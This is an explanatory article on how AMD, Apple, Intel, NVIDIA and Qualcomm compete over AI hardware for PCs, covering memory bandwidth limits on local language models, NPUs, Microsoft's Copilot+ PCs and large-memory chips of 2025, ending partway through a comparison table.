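# Competition among chip makers over AI hardware for personal computers

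## What running an AI model asks of a chip, in a PC and in a datacentre

Most people who use a chatbot send their text to a datacentre, where large chips run the AI model. A model can also run on the user's own laptop or desktop, which the industry calls client-side or local AI. Five companies sell the main processors for it: AMD, Apple, Intel, NVIDIA and Qualcomm. They have competed over AI hardware for personal computers since the first neural processors in 2017, and the competition grew much stronger from 2025, as PC chips with enough memory for large models came on sale. Wasson (2026), in *Mapping the PC SoC landscape*, credits local AI with driving a new generation of large systems on a chip (SoCs), which put the CPU, the graphics processor and other units in one package, all sharing the same memory.

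These chips are hard to compare because makers advertise their arithmetic speed, and much of the time that isn't what limits how fast a language model runs.

### Reading the prompt, then writing the answer

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are fixed during training. Running the model means multiplying the input by those numbers, layer after layer. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

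The work has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the processor reads the prompt. All of the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the processor can load a block of weights from memory and apply it to thousands of tokens before it needs the next block. It also saves intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache. The model needs these later to relate new tokens to earlier ones. In decode, the processor writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the one before it, so for each token the processor has to fetch the weights again, use each of them once and add an entry to the KV cache.

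Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, explain that arithmetic usually limits prefill and memory limits decode. *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on memory systems for AI, reports that decode in the Qwen3 model needs roughly 100 times as many bytes per arithmetic operation as prefill. vLLM (2026), the project behind a popular program for serving models, tested a 120-billion-parameter model on a DGX Spark, NVIDIA's small desktop AI computer. The machine read a 7,234-token prompt at nearly 1,900 tokens a second and then wrote at about 23.

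Apple's comparison of two laptop chips better separates the effects of memory speed and arithmetic speed, because the newer chip improved on the two by very different amounts. The M5 reads memory 28% faster than the M4 (153 gigabytes per second against 120) and adds matrix-multiplication units to its graphics processor. Apple ran six model configurations on both chips with 4,096-token prompts. The wait for the first token shrank by a factor of 3.3 to 4.1, while writing speed rose only 19 to 27%, just short of the gain in memory speed. Apple was testing its own product, but it had little to gain from showing that the new units barely increase writing speed.

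The split has exceptions. *SPAD* (2025), a design study of separate chips for each phase, found that memory speed matters more for prefill when prompts are very short (such as 64 tokens) or very long. It also found that arithmetic starts to limit decode when one chip serves very many requests together.

A PC needs enough memory to hold the model, enough memory bandwidth (gigabytes read per second) to generate text quickly, and enough computing power to process a long prompt quickly. A chip can have plenty of one of these and little of another.

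### Fitting the model into memory

Most developers publish their models' parameters as 16-bit numbers, which take up two bytes each. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 at 140 GB in this format. Few PCs have that much memory.

Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits. Four bits would bring 140 GB down to 35 GB, but the usual figure is about 40 GB because quantized files also carry scaling factors and often keep some layers at higher precision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), stores each quantized weight in 4 bits, with one scaling factor for every group of 32 weights (vLLM, 2025). The scaling factors raise the average to 4.25 bits per weight.

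Storing a model's numbers in four bits usually reduces its accuracy only slightly, but using fewer bits is riskier. Javat and Kazakov (2026) warn in *Silicon Showdown* that 2-bit versions degrade a model's intelligence, though they measured only speed and energy. Using fewer bits doesn't always make a model faster either, because the processor has to unpack the numbers before using them. Benazir and Lin (2025) found in *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* that a 2-bit model can run faster than a 1-bit one on Apple chips.

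Mixture-of-experts models reduce the amount of data a chip reads from memory for each token, but not the amount of memory needed to hold the model. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, four out of 128 in gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the total at 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for any one token. All 116.8 billion must stay in memory, taking up about 65 GB after quantization, because the router may pick any expert for the next token.

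The KV cache also takes up memory, and it grows with the conversation. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, Patel and Singh calculate that the cache takes 1.3 GB at about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB at about 128,000, which is more than the 4-bit model takes.

### The limit that bandwidth sets on writing speed

Since decode reads all the active weights again for every token, there is a simple ceiling:

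tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so a 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has to read 40 GB per token. For gpt-oss-120b the figure is about 5 GB, for reasons explained below.

| Memory system | Capacity | Bandwidth | Ceiling, dense 70B (40 GB per token) | Ceiling, gpt-oss-120b (5 GB per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
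| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 7 tokens/s | 55 tokens/s |
| Apple M3 Ultra | 96 GB as tested by Javat and Kazakov | 819 GB/s | 20 tokens/s | 164 tokens/s |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 graphics card | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 45 tokens/s, but the model does not fit | 358 tokens/s, but the model does not fit |

Seven tokens a second is tolerable for a short reply that someone reads as it appears. It is frustrating with a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. At that speed, 5,000 tokens of working would take about 12 minutes.

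The simple version of the rule overestimates the speed of gpt-oss-120b. Multiplying its 5.1 billion active parameters by 4.25 bits gives 2.7 GB per token, which suggests 100 tokens a second on a DGX Spark. *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, an owner's August 2026 post on NVIDIA's developer forum, reports 42 tokens a second with Ollama, a popular program for running local models.

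Part of the gap comes from the number formats. OpenAI quantized only the experts and left the attention and other layers at 16 bits. Going by the parameter counts in the model card, each token needs about 3.6 billion expert parameters at 4.25 bits (1.9 GB) and about 1.5 billion others at 16 bits (3.1 GB). The total of 5 GB lowers the ceiling to 55 tokens per second.

The rest comes from the memory itself, because 273 GB/s is a peak rate. In another thread on the same forum, *GB10 really does hit ~1 PFLOP NVFP4 (2:4 sparse)*, owners measured between 200 and 213 GB/s on machines built around the same chip. Dividing those rates by 5 GB gives 40 to 43 tokens a second. This matches the measured 42 more closely than such a rough estimate could be expected to, since it leaves out the KV cache and assumes that Ollama's copy of the model keeps the same layers at 16 bits.

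The same owner got 60.7 tokens a second from vLLM, which is above the ceiling, so that run must have read fewer bytes per token. Storing more layers in 4 bits would reduce the bytes read per token. So would speculative decoding, in which a helper that needs less compute guesses the next few tokens and the full model checks them all in a single pass over its weights. On a different model, speculative decoding raised the owner's speed from 30.3 to 54.9 tokens a second. The rule therefore caps the number of passes over the weights per second, and a pass normally yields one token.

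Long conversations further reduce the maximum generation speed. Patel and Singh give the size of a 16-bit KV cache as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × 2 bytes. In gpt-oss-120b, half of the 36 layers attend to the whole conversation, with 8 heads of size 64, so each token in the conversation adds about 37 kilobytes. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, the processor would have to read 4.8 GB of cache for every new token, nearly as much as it reads in weights.

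### Why a TOPS figure needs its number format

Makers usually quote arithmetic speed in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, or in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion FLOPS. Either figure means little unless the maker states how many bits the numbers being processed have. According to NVIDIA's description of its Blackwell graphics processors, the same cores handle 4-bit numbers at twice the rate of 8-bit ones. The RTX 5090 is rated at 3,352 "AI TOPS", but its speed at 8 bits is 1,676 TOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive*.

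The DGX Spark takes the practice further. NVIDIA (2025) advertised "1000 AI TOPS" in a datasheet, and NVIDIA's specification page now gives the same peak as up to 1 petaflop. According to a footnote to both, the figure is theoretical, uses 4-bit numbers and relies on sparsity. Here, sparsity means that two out of every four weights are zero and the chip skips them, which doubles the figure. Only models in that form get this speedup. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia DGX Spark review* calls the petaflop figure "mostly marketing".

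The chip can reach a petaflop (1,000 trillion operations a second), though. The forum thread on the petaflop describes a small test program that keeps all its data in the chip's registers, so memory speed doesn't affect the result. The program reached about 511 trillion operations a second without sparsity and just over 1,000 trillion with sparsity. A real matrix multiplication, which has to use memory, peaked at around 375 trillion.

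A laptop chip rated at 50 TOPS with 8-bit numbers would look 20 times slower than one rated at "1,000 TOPS". Without sparsity, the larger figure falls to 500, and converting it to 8 bits reduces it to about 250, so the real gap is about fivefold. Researchers also mix up these ratings. Benazir and Lin's hardware table lists 38 TOPS for an Apple M4 machine in a row of 32-bit floating-point speeds, although 38 TOPS is Apple's rating for that chip's neural processor.

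Even a corrected figure is almost irrelevant to decode for a single user. In the thread's example, a model with 3 billion active parameters generates 120 tokens a second. At two operations per parameter, it needs 0.7 trillion operations a second, about 0.15% of what the DGX Spark can do without sparsity. The rest of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused until it has to process a long prompt.

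### Where in the PC the model runs

The CPU can use all of the system's memory, so it rarely lacks capacity, but in an ordinary desktop that memory is slow. Ma and Patterson give 51 GB/s for one module of common DDR5 memory, so a pair supplies about 100 GB/s. The CPU is also slow at the arithmetic of prefill. Benazir and Lin cite 0.12 trillion integer operations a second for the CPU in Apple's M2 Ultra and 27 trillion floating-point operations a second for its graphics processor. The two tests measure different things, so the ratio is rough, but the gap is too large for that to explain.

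Integrated graphics, the graphics processor inside an SoC, shares one pool of memory with the CPU. This is called unified memory, and it lets the graphics processor use most of the machine's memory without copying anything. How fast it generates text depends on the memory bandwidth the maker built in. Among the Apple machines that Javat and Kazakov tested, all with integrated graphics, bandwidth ran from 68 GB/s on an M1 to 819 GB/s on an M3 Ultra, a 12-fold range.

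An NPU, or neural processing unit, is a low-power block that does only neural-network arithmetic. In an SoC it reads the same memory as the graphics processor, so it has no advantage in capacity or bandwidth and faces the same ceiling on decode. Wasson traces many NPUs back to small, constant jobs such as face detection for cameras, and describes them as more efficient than graphics processors but less flexible. According to Benazir and Lin, Apple's NPU supports only small models. NPUs have since taken on some generative AI, but a high TOPS rating is still a better guide to an NPU's performance on short background tasks and prompt reading than to its writing speed.

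A discrete graphics card has its own memory, which is fast but limited in size. Tom's Hardware's review of the DGX Spark compares that machine with NVIDIA's RTX 5070 card, whose graphics processor has the same core count. The card has 12 GB of memory at 672 GB/s, while the DGX Spark has 128 GB at 273 GB/s. The card generates text more than twice as fast when the model fits in its memory, but it loses that advantage with larger models because the link between the card and the PC carries only 32 to 64 GB/s.

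The usual remedy is to leave some layers in system memory and let the CPU compute them. If the 40 GB model from the earlier example has 30 GB on an RTX 5090 and 10 GB in system memory at 100 GB/s, the card reads its share in 17 milliseconds per token and the CPU needs 100 milliseconds for the rest. The PC then produces at best 8 or 9 tokens a second instead of 45, and a quarter of the model takes 85% of the time. Javat and Kazakov measured speed losses above 90%, although their all-on-card runs used more heavily quantized copies, which are faster anyway. Mixture-of-experts models slow down less because they read only a small part of their weights for each token. In *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025), a blogger's comparison, gpt-oss-120b still wrote 12 tokens a second on a PC whose card could take only 22% of the work.

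### What a datacentre accelerator adds

A datacentre accelerator gets its speed from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. Ma and Patterson list up to 1,254 GB/s per stack for the generation used on NVIDIA's Blackwell datacentre chips, which carry eight stacks, and 2,048 GB/s for the generation that arrived in 2026. *Inside Blackwell*, a lecture on the design, gives a total of 192 GB at 8,000 GB/s. That is 29 times the bandwidth of a DGX Spark, and it would raise the ceiling for the dense 70-billion-parameter model to 200 tokens a second. HBM is expensive, and its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025 while ordinary memory got cheaper, before the prices of both jumped in 2026. Ma and Patterson consider HBM infeasible for mobile devices.

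Accelerators also have fast links to one another. A Blackwell chip's links carry 1,800 GB/s, about 28 times as much as the fastest slot for a PC's graphics card. Operators need these links because the largest models don't fit in one chip's memory, especially mixture-of-experts models, which keep every expert in memory. For example, vLLM's *DeepSeek-V3.2 on GB300* split a large Chinese open-weight model across two chips to test it.

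The most important difference between a PC and a datacentre is the number of users. If eight people are waiting for a token from the same dense model, the chip can read the weights once and apply them to all eight conversations. This is called batching, and it uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Older software started a group of requests together and waited for the longest one to finish before starting the next group. vLLM and similar programs use continuous batching, which lets requests join and leave after every token.

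SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Chip comparison* measured 8,610 tokens a second per chip for gpt-oss-120b on NVIDIA's older H100, with each user receiving 54 tokens a second. The total must include the prompts, which were eight times as long as the answers in this test. Each chip therefore wrote about 960 tokens a second, enough for about 18 users. A DGX Spark runs the model at a similar speed for one user.

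Each conversation in a batch needs its own KV cache. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025), another hardware design study, shows that larger batches make better use of a chip's arithmetic units but need more memory. Memory limits PC chips at small batch sizes. The petaflop thread estimates that a DGX Spark would need about 450 simultaneous conversations to keep its arithmetic units busy with the model that has 3 billion active parameters. vLLM's recommended settings for its 120-billion-parameter model allow only four, because beyond that the extra memory traffic can cancel the gain from batching and the wait for the first token rises sharply.

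Mixture-of-experts models also gain relatively little from small batches. Eight conversations on gpt-oss-120b can share one read of the 3.1 GB that every token needs, but each uses its own experts, so the 1.9 GB of expert weights per token takes close to eight separate reads. Total output should therefore a little more than double. The owner who tried eight requests at once under vLLM got 116 to 153 tokens a second in total, against 60.7 for one request, a factor of 1.9 to 2.5. A datacentre chip serving hundreds of users needs nearly every expert at every step, so it can spread those reads across all the users.

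## 2017 to 2024: neural processors and Microsoft's 40-TOPS requirement

AI hardware reached consumers in phones before it reached PCs. Apple put an NPU, which it calls the Neural Engine, into the A11 phone chip in 2017 and into the M1, its first Mac processor, in 2020. Every Apple phone and Mac chip since then has had one, according to *Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026), a book-length study that reverse-engineers the unit. Apple rated the M1's engine at 11 trillion operations a second. Bryngelson measured about 12 trillion with 16-bit numbers on a chip of that generation, so the rating holds up for work that suits the engine.

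NVIDIA instead built its AI hardware into the graphics processor. In 2017 it introduced Tensor Cores, units that multiply small matrices, in a datacentre chip, and in 2018 it added them to its GeForce RTX 20 gaming cards. Games used them mainly for DLSS, which renders frames at low resolution and sharpens them with a neural network. Tensor Cores can use the graphics card's fast memory, but running them also means running a graphics processor that draws a lot of power.

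Qualcomm was the first to bring NPUs to Windows machines, in the chips it supplied for Microsoft's Surface tablets from 2020. AMD followed in 2023 with the Ryzen 7040 laptop chips, and Intel in December 2023 with the first Core Ultra, codenamed Meteor Lake.

| Year | Chip | Maker's rating for the NPU |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Apple A11 (phones) | 0.6 TOPS |
| 2020 | Apple M1 (Macs) | 11 TOPS |
| 2023 | AMD Ryzen 7040 | 10 TOPS |
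| 2023 | Intel Core Ultra, first series | 11 TOPS |
| 2024 | Qualcomm Snapdragon X Elite | 45 TOPS |
| 2024 | AMD Ryzen AI 300 | 50 TOPS |
| 2024 | Intel Core Ultra 200V | 48 TOPS |

Intel's first NPU rating can be calculated from the hardware described in *NITRO* (Fei and Abdelfattah, 2024), which had 4,096 multiply-and-add units running at 1.4 GHz. Counting each multiply-and-add as two operations gives 11.5 trillion operations a second (TOPS). The same chip's graphics processor was rated at 18 TOPS, so speed was not the reason for including the NPU.

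### How an NPU saves power

A neural network spends nearly all its time multiplying numbers and adding the results. A CPU does this with general-purpose hardware, which uses energy to fetch, decode and schedule instructions as well as to multiply. An NPU leaves out most of that hardware. Qualcomm's NPU, as *T-MAN* (2025) describes it, has one matrix unit that works on a tile of 32 by 32 numbers at a time, four to six vector units, and a small scalar unit.

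The numbers are also short, usually 8 or 16 bits, so the chip moves and multiplies fewer bits for each result. The data stays close to the multipliers, in a small on-chip memory. In AMD's second-generation NPU, that memory supplies 800 GB/s, against at most 120 GB/s from the PC's main memory, according to *NPU Hardware Evaluation v1.0* (2026). Fetching a number from main memory takes far more energy than fetching it from on-chip memory, so an NPU saves the most energy when it can reuse data many times before fetching more.

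Camera effects suit this design well. Vision networks typically use convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in a picture, so it needs a lot of arithmetic but little data. Bryngelson found that the M1's engine ran one convolution 3.8 times as fast as the same chip's graphics processor, with 9 times the energy efficiency. The engine drew under 2 watts during sustained convolution and almost nothing when idle. Before 2024, Windows laptops used their NPUs for this kind of job. Microsoft's Windows Studio Effects blur the background of a video call, keep the speaker in the frame and make the speaker's eyes appear to look at the camera. These effects may run for hours on battery power while the user wants the rest of the computer free for other work.

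The Neural Engine's advantage shrinks as the data grows. On a large matrix multiplication, the M1's graphics processor was about twice as fast as the engine, although it drew 32.5 watts and the engine drew 4.4. Once the data in use exceeds about 2 MB, the engine has to wait for main memory. Starting even a small job on it takes about 0.23 milliseconds.

Generating text is close to the worst case for a neural processor. Bryngelson calculates that a program must do about 141 operations for every byte it reads from main memory to keep the M1's Neural Engine busy. Generating text with a 4-bit model takes about four, because each byte holds two weights and each weight needs one multiplication and one addition. At that rate the engine would use less than 3% of its arithmetic capacity.

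The other main limit is that developers have to compile a model for an NPU in advance, with every input size fixed. Camera frames are always the same size, but a conversation and its KV cache grow with each token. Fei and Abdelfattah worked around this on Intel's first Core Ultra by reserving a cache of the maximum length, then zero-filling and masking the unused part. This gives correct answers, but the NPU does the arithmetic for a full-length conversation at every step. Raising the maximum from 128 to 2,048 tokens added about 0.4 seconds per generated token for an 8-billion-parameter model. Compiling that model in one piece needed more than 96 GB of memory, so they split it into parts.

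### The Copilot+ PC programme

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Copilot+ PCs, a category of Windows computer defined mainly by the NPU. To use the name, a PC needed an NPU capable of at least 40 TOPS and, as KitGuru listed at the time, 16 GB of memory and 256 GB of storage. Microsoft's launch announcement, *Introducing Copilot+ PCs* (2024), gave a starting price of $999 and a sale date of 18 June.

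No Intel or AMD laptop then on sale qualified. The first Copilot+ PCs, sold by Microsoft, Acer, ASUS, Dell, HP, Lenovo and Samsung, all used Qualcomm's Snapdragon X Elite or X Plus, whose NPU Qualcomm rated at 45 TOPS. This was a rare opening for Qualcomm. According to 권 (2026), in *퀄컴이 닦은 길에 엔비디아 진입...Arm 윈도 PC 경쟁 본격화*, Qualcomm had supplied practically all the chips for Arm-based Windows PCs since 2017 but had taken little business from Intel and AMD.

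Qualcomm's hardware head start lasted a few weeks against AMD and about three months against Intel. AMD's Ryzen AI 300 went on sale in July 2024 and Intel's Core Ultra 200V in September. AMD reached 50 TOPS partly by making each NPU core do more per clock cycle. For 8-bit arithmetic, *Striking the Balance* (2025) measured 384 to 451 multiply-and-adds per cycle on the new design, against 192 to 233 on the 2023 design. Qualcomm's software lead lasted longer because Microsoft promised the Copilot+ features for AMD and Intel chips only "at a later date", through Windows updates. In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced Surface Copilot+ PCs with Intel chips for businesses.

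Microsoft used the NPU for a handful of Windows features. Cocreator, in Paint, turned a rough sketch and a text prompt into a picture while the user drew. Restyle Image redrew photographs in a chosen style. Live Captions translated speech from more than 40 languages into English, even offline, and Studio Effects gained new filters. Some other companies also moved functions to the NPU. The video editor DaVinci Resolve used it to pick out people and objects in footage, and CapCut used it to remove backgrounds. Most of these are short or continuous tasks for fairly small models, much like the earlier camera effects.

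Recall, the most ambitious feature, took frequent snapshots of the screen and analysed them with models on the PC, so that the user could search for anything that had appeared there by describing it. Microsoft stressed that the snapshots never left the computer. But security researchers who tried early versions found that Recall kept the text it extracted in an ordinary database file, which any program running under the user's account could read. Malware could have copied a searchable record of weeks of the user's activity.

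On 7 June Microsoft said that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on, and that opening it would require a face, fingerprint or PIN check. On 13 June, five days before the first Copilot+ PCs went on sale, it withdrew Recall, their headline feature, from the launch. Volunteer testers got a redesigned version in November 2024, and Microsoft released it generally in April 2025, ten months after the PCs went on sale.

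### NVIDIA's objection

NVIDIA had the most to lose from a definition based on NPUs, since a gaming laptop with a powerful graphics card but a slow NPU didn't count as a Copilot+ PC. It argued that Microsoft's specification was enough only for basic AI work, according to *Rise of the AI PC*, an article on the launch. *A Review on Edge Large Language Models* (2024) lists NVIDIA's RTX 4070 laptop card at 321 TOPS, on paper eight times Microsoft's minimum. NVIDIA responded with "RTX AI PCs" from ASUS and MSI, which paired its cards with AMD processors whose NPUs would eventually run the Copilot+ features as well.

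Supporters of NPUs responded by citing energy use and battery life. Microsoft claimed that Copilot+ PCs were up to 100 times as efficient at AI work as a PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4080, which it identified in a footnote. In the test, a small language model repeatedly read 512-token prompts without writing answers. This phase, called prefill, suits an NPU best. Microsoft's battery figures, up to 22 hours of video or 15 hours of web browsing, are for the whole laptop and do not measure the NPU's contribution.

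Each side was right about certain jobs. A graphics card draws tens of watts, too much for blurring a background through an afternoon of video calls, but it is better suited than a 40-TOPS NPU to generating high-resolution images in bulk. The argument over TOPS was mostly irrelevant to language models, many of which are too large for the 8 GB of memory on the RTX 4070 laptop card.

### Language models on NPUs

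Early tests of language models on NPUs gave poor results. In late 2024 Fei and Abdelfattah ran Meta's Llama models on a laptop with the first Core Ultra, using the same fixed-size version on all three processors. The 8-billion-parameter model generated 2.9 tokens a second on the NPU, 3.7 on the integrated graphics processor and 1.6 on the CPU. The graphics processor's figure is unreliable because a software fault made it produce gibberish. Quantization, which should have helped, sped up the CPU and the graphics processor but not the NPU. One 4-bit format slowed the NPU down, and with two other formats the model didn't compile.

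Qualcomm's NPU did much better in a test reported in *Energy-Efficient On-Device RAG on a Mobile NPU* (Cheng and Lai, 2026). Cheng and Lai built a program that answers questions by searching a collection of documents and passing the relevant extracts to a language model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They ran 120 questions on a Dell XPS 13 with a Snapdragon X Elite and changed only the processor that ran the language model and the search model.

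| Average over 120 questions | NPU | CPU | Integrated graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the prompt | 787 tokens/s | 43 tokens/s | 25 tokens/s |
| Writing the answer | 14.2 tokens/s | 8.2 tokens/s | 4.7 tokens/s |
| Time per question | 9.5 s | 38 s | 64 s |
| Energy per question | 315 J | 1,251 J | 2,051 J |

As expected, the gain was huge in prefill and modest in decode. Almost all the energy saving came from finishing sooner, because the laptop drew about 33 watts whichever processor did the work. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, rated the answers from all three processors about equally good.

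Some of this gain probably comes from software, though. Cheng and Lai attribute the integrated graphics processor's slow results to the hardware, but *T-MAN* gives it a peak of 4.6 trillion operations a second and the CPU less than 1 trillion. A processor with several times the CPU's arithmetic capacity shouldn't read prompts more slowly, which suggests that the software is responsible. The CPU and the graphics processor both ran llama.cpp, a popular open-source runtime, while the NPU ran Qualcomm's own. Cheng and Lai also suggest that memory speed limits decoding, but all three processors share one pool of memory, so a threefold spread in their decode speeds would be odd if that were true. Better-tuned software for the CPU and graphics processor would probably narrow the gap, perhaps by a lot.

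The NPU version was also limited by its fixed input size. It could take in only 4,096 tokens, so it worked with fewer and shorter extracts. That didn't matter for simple questions about Wikipedia passages, but on abbreviated questions about company filings, the NPU version gave a substantive answer to 9% and the CPU version to 44%. Both declined to answer the rest. The models also had to load from largest to smallest, or the NPU ran out of room.

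The clearest evidence on when an NPU is worth using comes from AMD's chips. In *HeteroMosaic*, Jun, Pang and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for AMD, tested three chips with the same NPU but very different graphics processors. They compared three ways of reading a prompt: using the graphics processor alone, giving the large matrix multiplications to the NPU, and using their own scheduler, which splits the work between the two. The ratio of the average results for the first two methods gives a rough measure of how much the NPU helps.

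| AMD chip | Graphics compute units | Prompt reading with the NPU doing the heavy work, relative to graphics alone | Both together, relative to graphics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 7 350 | 8 | about 1.7× | 2.30× |
| Ryzen AI 9 HX 370 | 16 | about 0.9× | 1.50× |
| Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 40 | about 0.4× | 1.17× |

On a cheap chip with weak graphics, the NPU is better than the graphics processor at processing prompts, but it is hardly needed on a large chip. On the Ryzen AI 7 350, the scheduler used both processors to cut the wait after a 2,048-token prompt to 2.66 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 8.05 seconds for llama.cpp on the graphics processor. Some of this gain came from better software, since Jun and colleagues' code for the graphics processor alone also consistently beat llama.cpp. Decode speed barely changed, at 0.98 to 1.13 times that of the graphics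 processor alone across four models and three chips, because the graphics processor could already use most of the memory bandwidth.

An NPU can process prompts on its own. *TileFuse* (2026) reports that the NPU in the Ryzen AI 7 350 reads 1,024-token prompts at about 500 tokens a second with a Llama model of the same size. That is fast enough for a question with a few pages attached, but slow for a program that gives the model tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

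Energy efficiency is the stronger argument for NPUs, but the most prominent ratios tend to come from single operations. *Programming AMD XDNA NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (2026) tested attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones, over 32,000 tokens. AMD's NPU was 31.5 times as energy-efficient as the CPU and 6.5 times as energy-efficient as the integrated graphics. For whole models, Jun and colleagues report energy savings of up to 45%.

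An NPU can lose its energy advantage if it is used carelessly. *Efficient Mixture-of-Experts LLM Inference with Apple Silicon NPUs* (2026) ran a mixture-of-experts model on a Mac with an M2 Ultra. A version that carefully divided the work between the NPU and the CPU used 1.8 times less energy than the CPU alone. A version that simply let Apple's standard software run the model using the NPU used about twice as much energy as the CPU. Much of the waste came from passing data back and forth.

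Faster processing can also reduce accuracy. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026), a study of phones with Qualcomm NPUs, found that quantizing the values that flow through a model, as well as its weights, more than doubled throughput and cut energy use by over half. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, by 4.7 to 20.7%. Cheng and Lai's judge found no such loss in short factual answers, which are an easy test.

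Software support has improved considerably since Fei and Abdelfattah had to rewrite Llama by hand. llama.cpp, which used to run only on CPUs and graphics processors, can now run on Qualcomm's NPU and, through Intel's OpenVINO toolkit, on Intel's. In mid-2026 it still left most of the Qualcomm chip idle. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* found that llama.cpp used only the NPU's vector units and not its matrix unit, so large multiplications took over 20 times as many cycles as in Qualcomm's own software. By October, *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) had identified GenieX, a runtime built on the same open-source NPU code, as the best performer on Qualcomm NPUs. AMD has its own Ryzen AI software, and Microsoft's Windows ML now gives Windows developers one way to use every maker's NPU. On Macs, developers can use the Neural Engine only through Apple's Core ML, which assigns each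 part of a model to a processor without showing the developer where it runs.

An NPU is now a reasonable way to run a small model on a thin laptop, especially for reading, but it adds little on a chip with strong graphics. Wasson wonders whether NPUs will remain efficient when makers add the flexibility that newer models need, and whether it makes sense for a chip to have both an NPU and a graphics processor.

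### Whether buyers wanted an "AI PC"

Microsoft expected PC makers to sell 50 million Copilot+ PCs in the first year. It is hard to judge demand for them from sales shares. The research firm Canalys classed about a fifth of PCs shipped in the third quarter of 2024 as "AI-capable", but it counted any machine with an NPU, and nearly half of those were Macs. Once every new laptop chip has an NPU, the share rises whether or not buyers want one.

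Statements from buyers and sellers are more informative, and most suggest that AI was not a strong reason to buy a PC. In a survey Intel commissioned in late 2024, more than four in ten European consumers regarded AI PCs as a gimmick or something for the future. In April 2025 Intel told investors that demand was strongest for its older, cheaper chips, which had no NPU. Dell brought back its XPS laptop brand in January 2026, a year after dropping it, and conceded that AI alone wasn't a good enough reason to buy a PC. This comes from TechSpot's *Nobody wanted an "AI PC," so Microsoft stopped calling it that* (2026), which also reports that people who bought AI PCs mostly needed a new computer, and the new ones happened to include NPUs.

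Microsoft then let the Copilot+ programme fade. At Build, its developer conference, in 2026 it promoted AI agents that run on the PC, but not Copilot+ PCs. APH Networks' *At Build 2026, Microsoft Sent a Clear Message* (2026) reports that the only person who raised their features with PCMag's reporter was a protester complaining about Recall. Microsoft also started selling Surface models with 8 GB of memory, half its minimum for Copilot+ PCs, when memory was scarce and expensive. Windows Latest (2026) noted that one of them, a business laptop, still cost $1,299.

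Buyers of the cheaper consumer models don't get Recall, Studio Effects, translated captions or Click to Do, which suggests actions for whatever is on the screen. Digital Citizen's *Microsoft's New 8GB Surface PCs Skip Copilot+ Features* suggested some of them wouldn't mind. Windows Central's *Microsoft accidentally made a better Surface by failing its own AI requirements* described the Copilot+ brand as neutral for many buyers and noted that glowing reviews of a new ASUS laptop hadn't mentioned it.

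In September 2026, the head of Microsoft's Surface division confirmed to Bowden that new Surface computers no longer carry the Copilot+ name, though they still support the features (Bowden, 2026, *Microsoft backs away from Copilot PC branding as OEMs abandon the label*). Qualcomm's head of PC chips said much the same, according to TechSpot.

Hsiao (2026), in *Intel's AI PCs are selling*, however, reported in October that Intel's sales of AI PC chips were growing while the overall PC market shrank. That could mean buyers have started to value the NPU. But sales would also grow if Intel simply replaced its older chips with newer ones, and Hsiao treats the growth as a better mix of products rather than a recovery in demand.

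A stronger sign is that some buyers have become interested in running AI on their own machines as an alternative to paying for cloud computing. *Could now finally be a good time to buy an AI PC?* (Hale, 2026) describes this view as growing. This use needs much larger models than those behind Live Captions, and far more memory than the 16 GB that Microsoft required in 2024.

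## 2025: PC chips with large shared memory

In January 2025 AMD announced two laptop chips. The Ryzen AI 7 350 was for mainstream machines. The Ryzen AI Max+ 395, codenamed Strix Halo, has five times as many graphics units and a memory connection twice as wide. AMD (2025) rated the NPU in both at 50 TOPS. So buyers couldn't tell which chip was suited to large language models by comparing NPU ratings, which Microsoft had used to define an AI PC eight months earlier.

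By then, the best open-weight models needed more memory than ordinary PCs had. Copilot+ PCs, for example, were required to have only 16 GB. Meta's Llama 3.3, released in December 2024, has 70 billion parameters and takes up about 58 GB at a common 6-bit setting. DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese lab released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters and needs about 360 GB even at 4.25 bits per parameter. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August, needs about 65 GB.

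DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b made large but fairly slow memory much more useful because they are mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek R1 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so a PC reads about 20 GB per token instead of the full 360 GB.

Chips from three makers had enough shared memory for models of 60 GB or more. The table compares them with NVIDIA's fastest gaming card, the GeForce RTX 5090. The last row shows the bandwidth limit for a dense model that fills the whole memory.

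| | AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | Apple M3 Ultra (Mac Studio) | NVIDIA DGX Spark | NVIDIA RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | up to 128 GB | 96 to 512 GB | 128 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bus | 256 bits | 1,024 bits | 256 bits | 512 bits |
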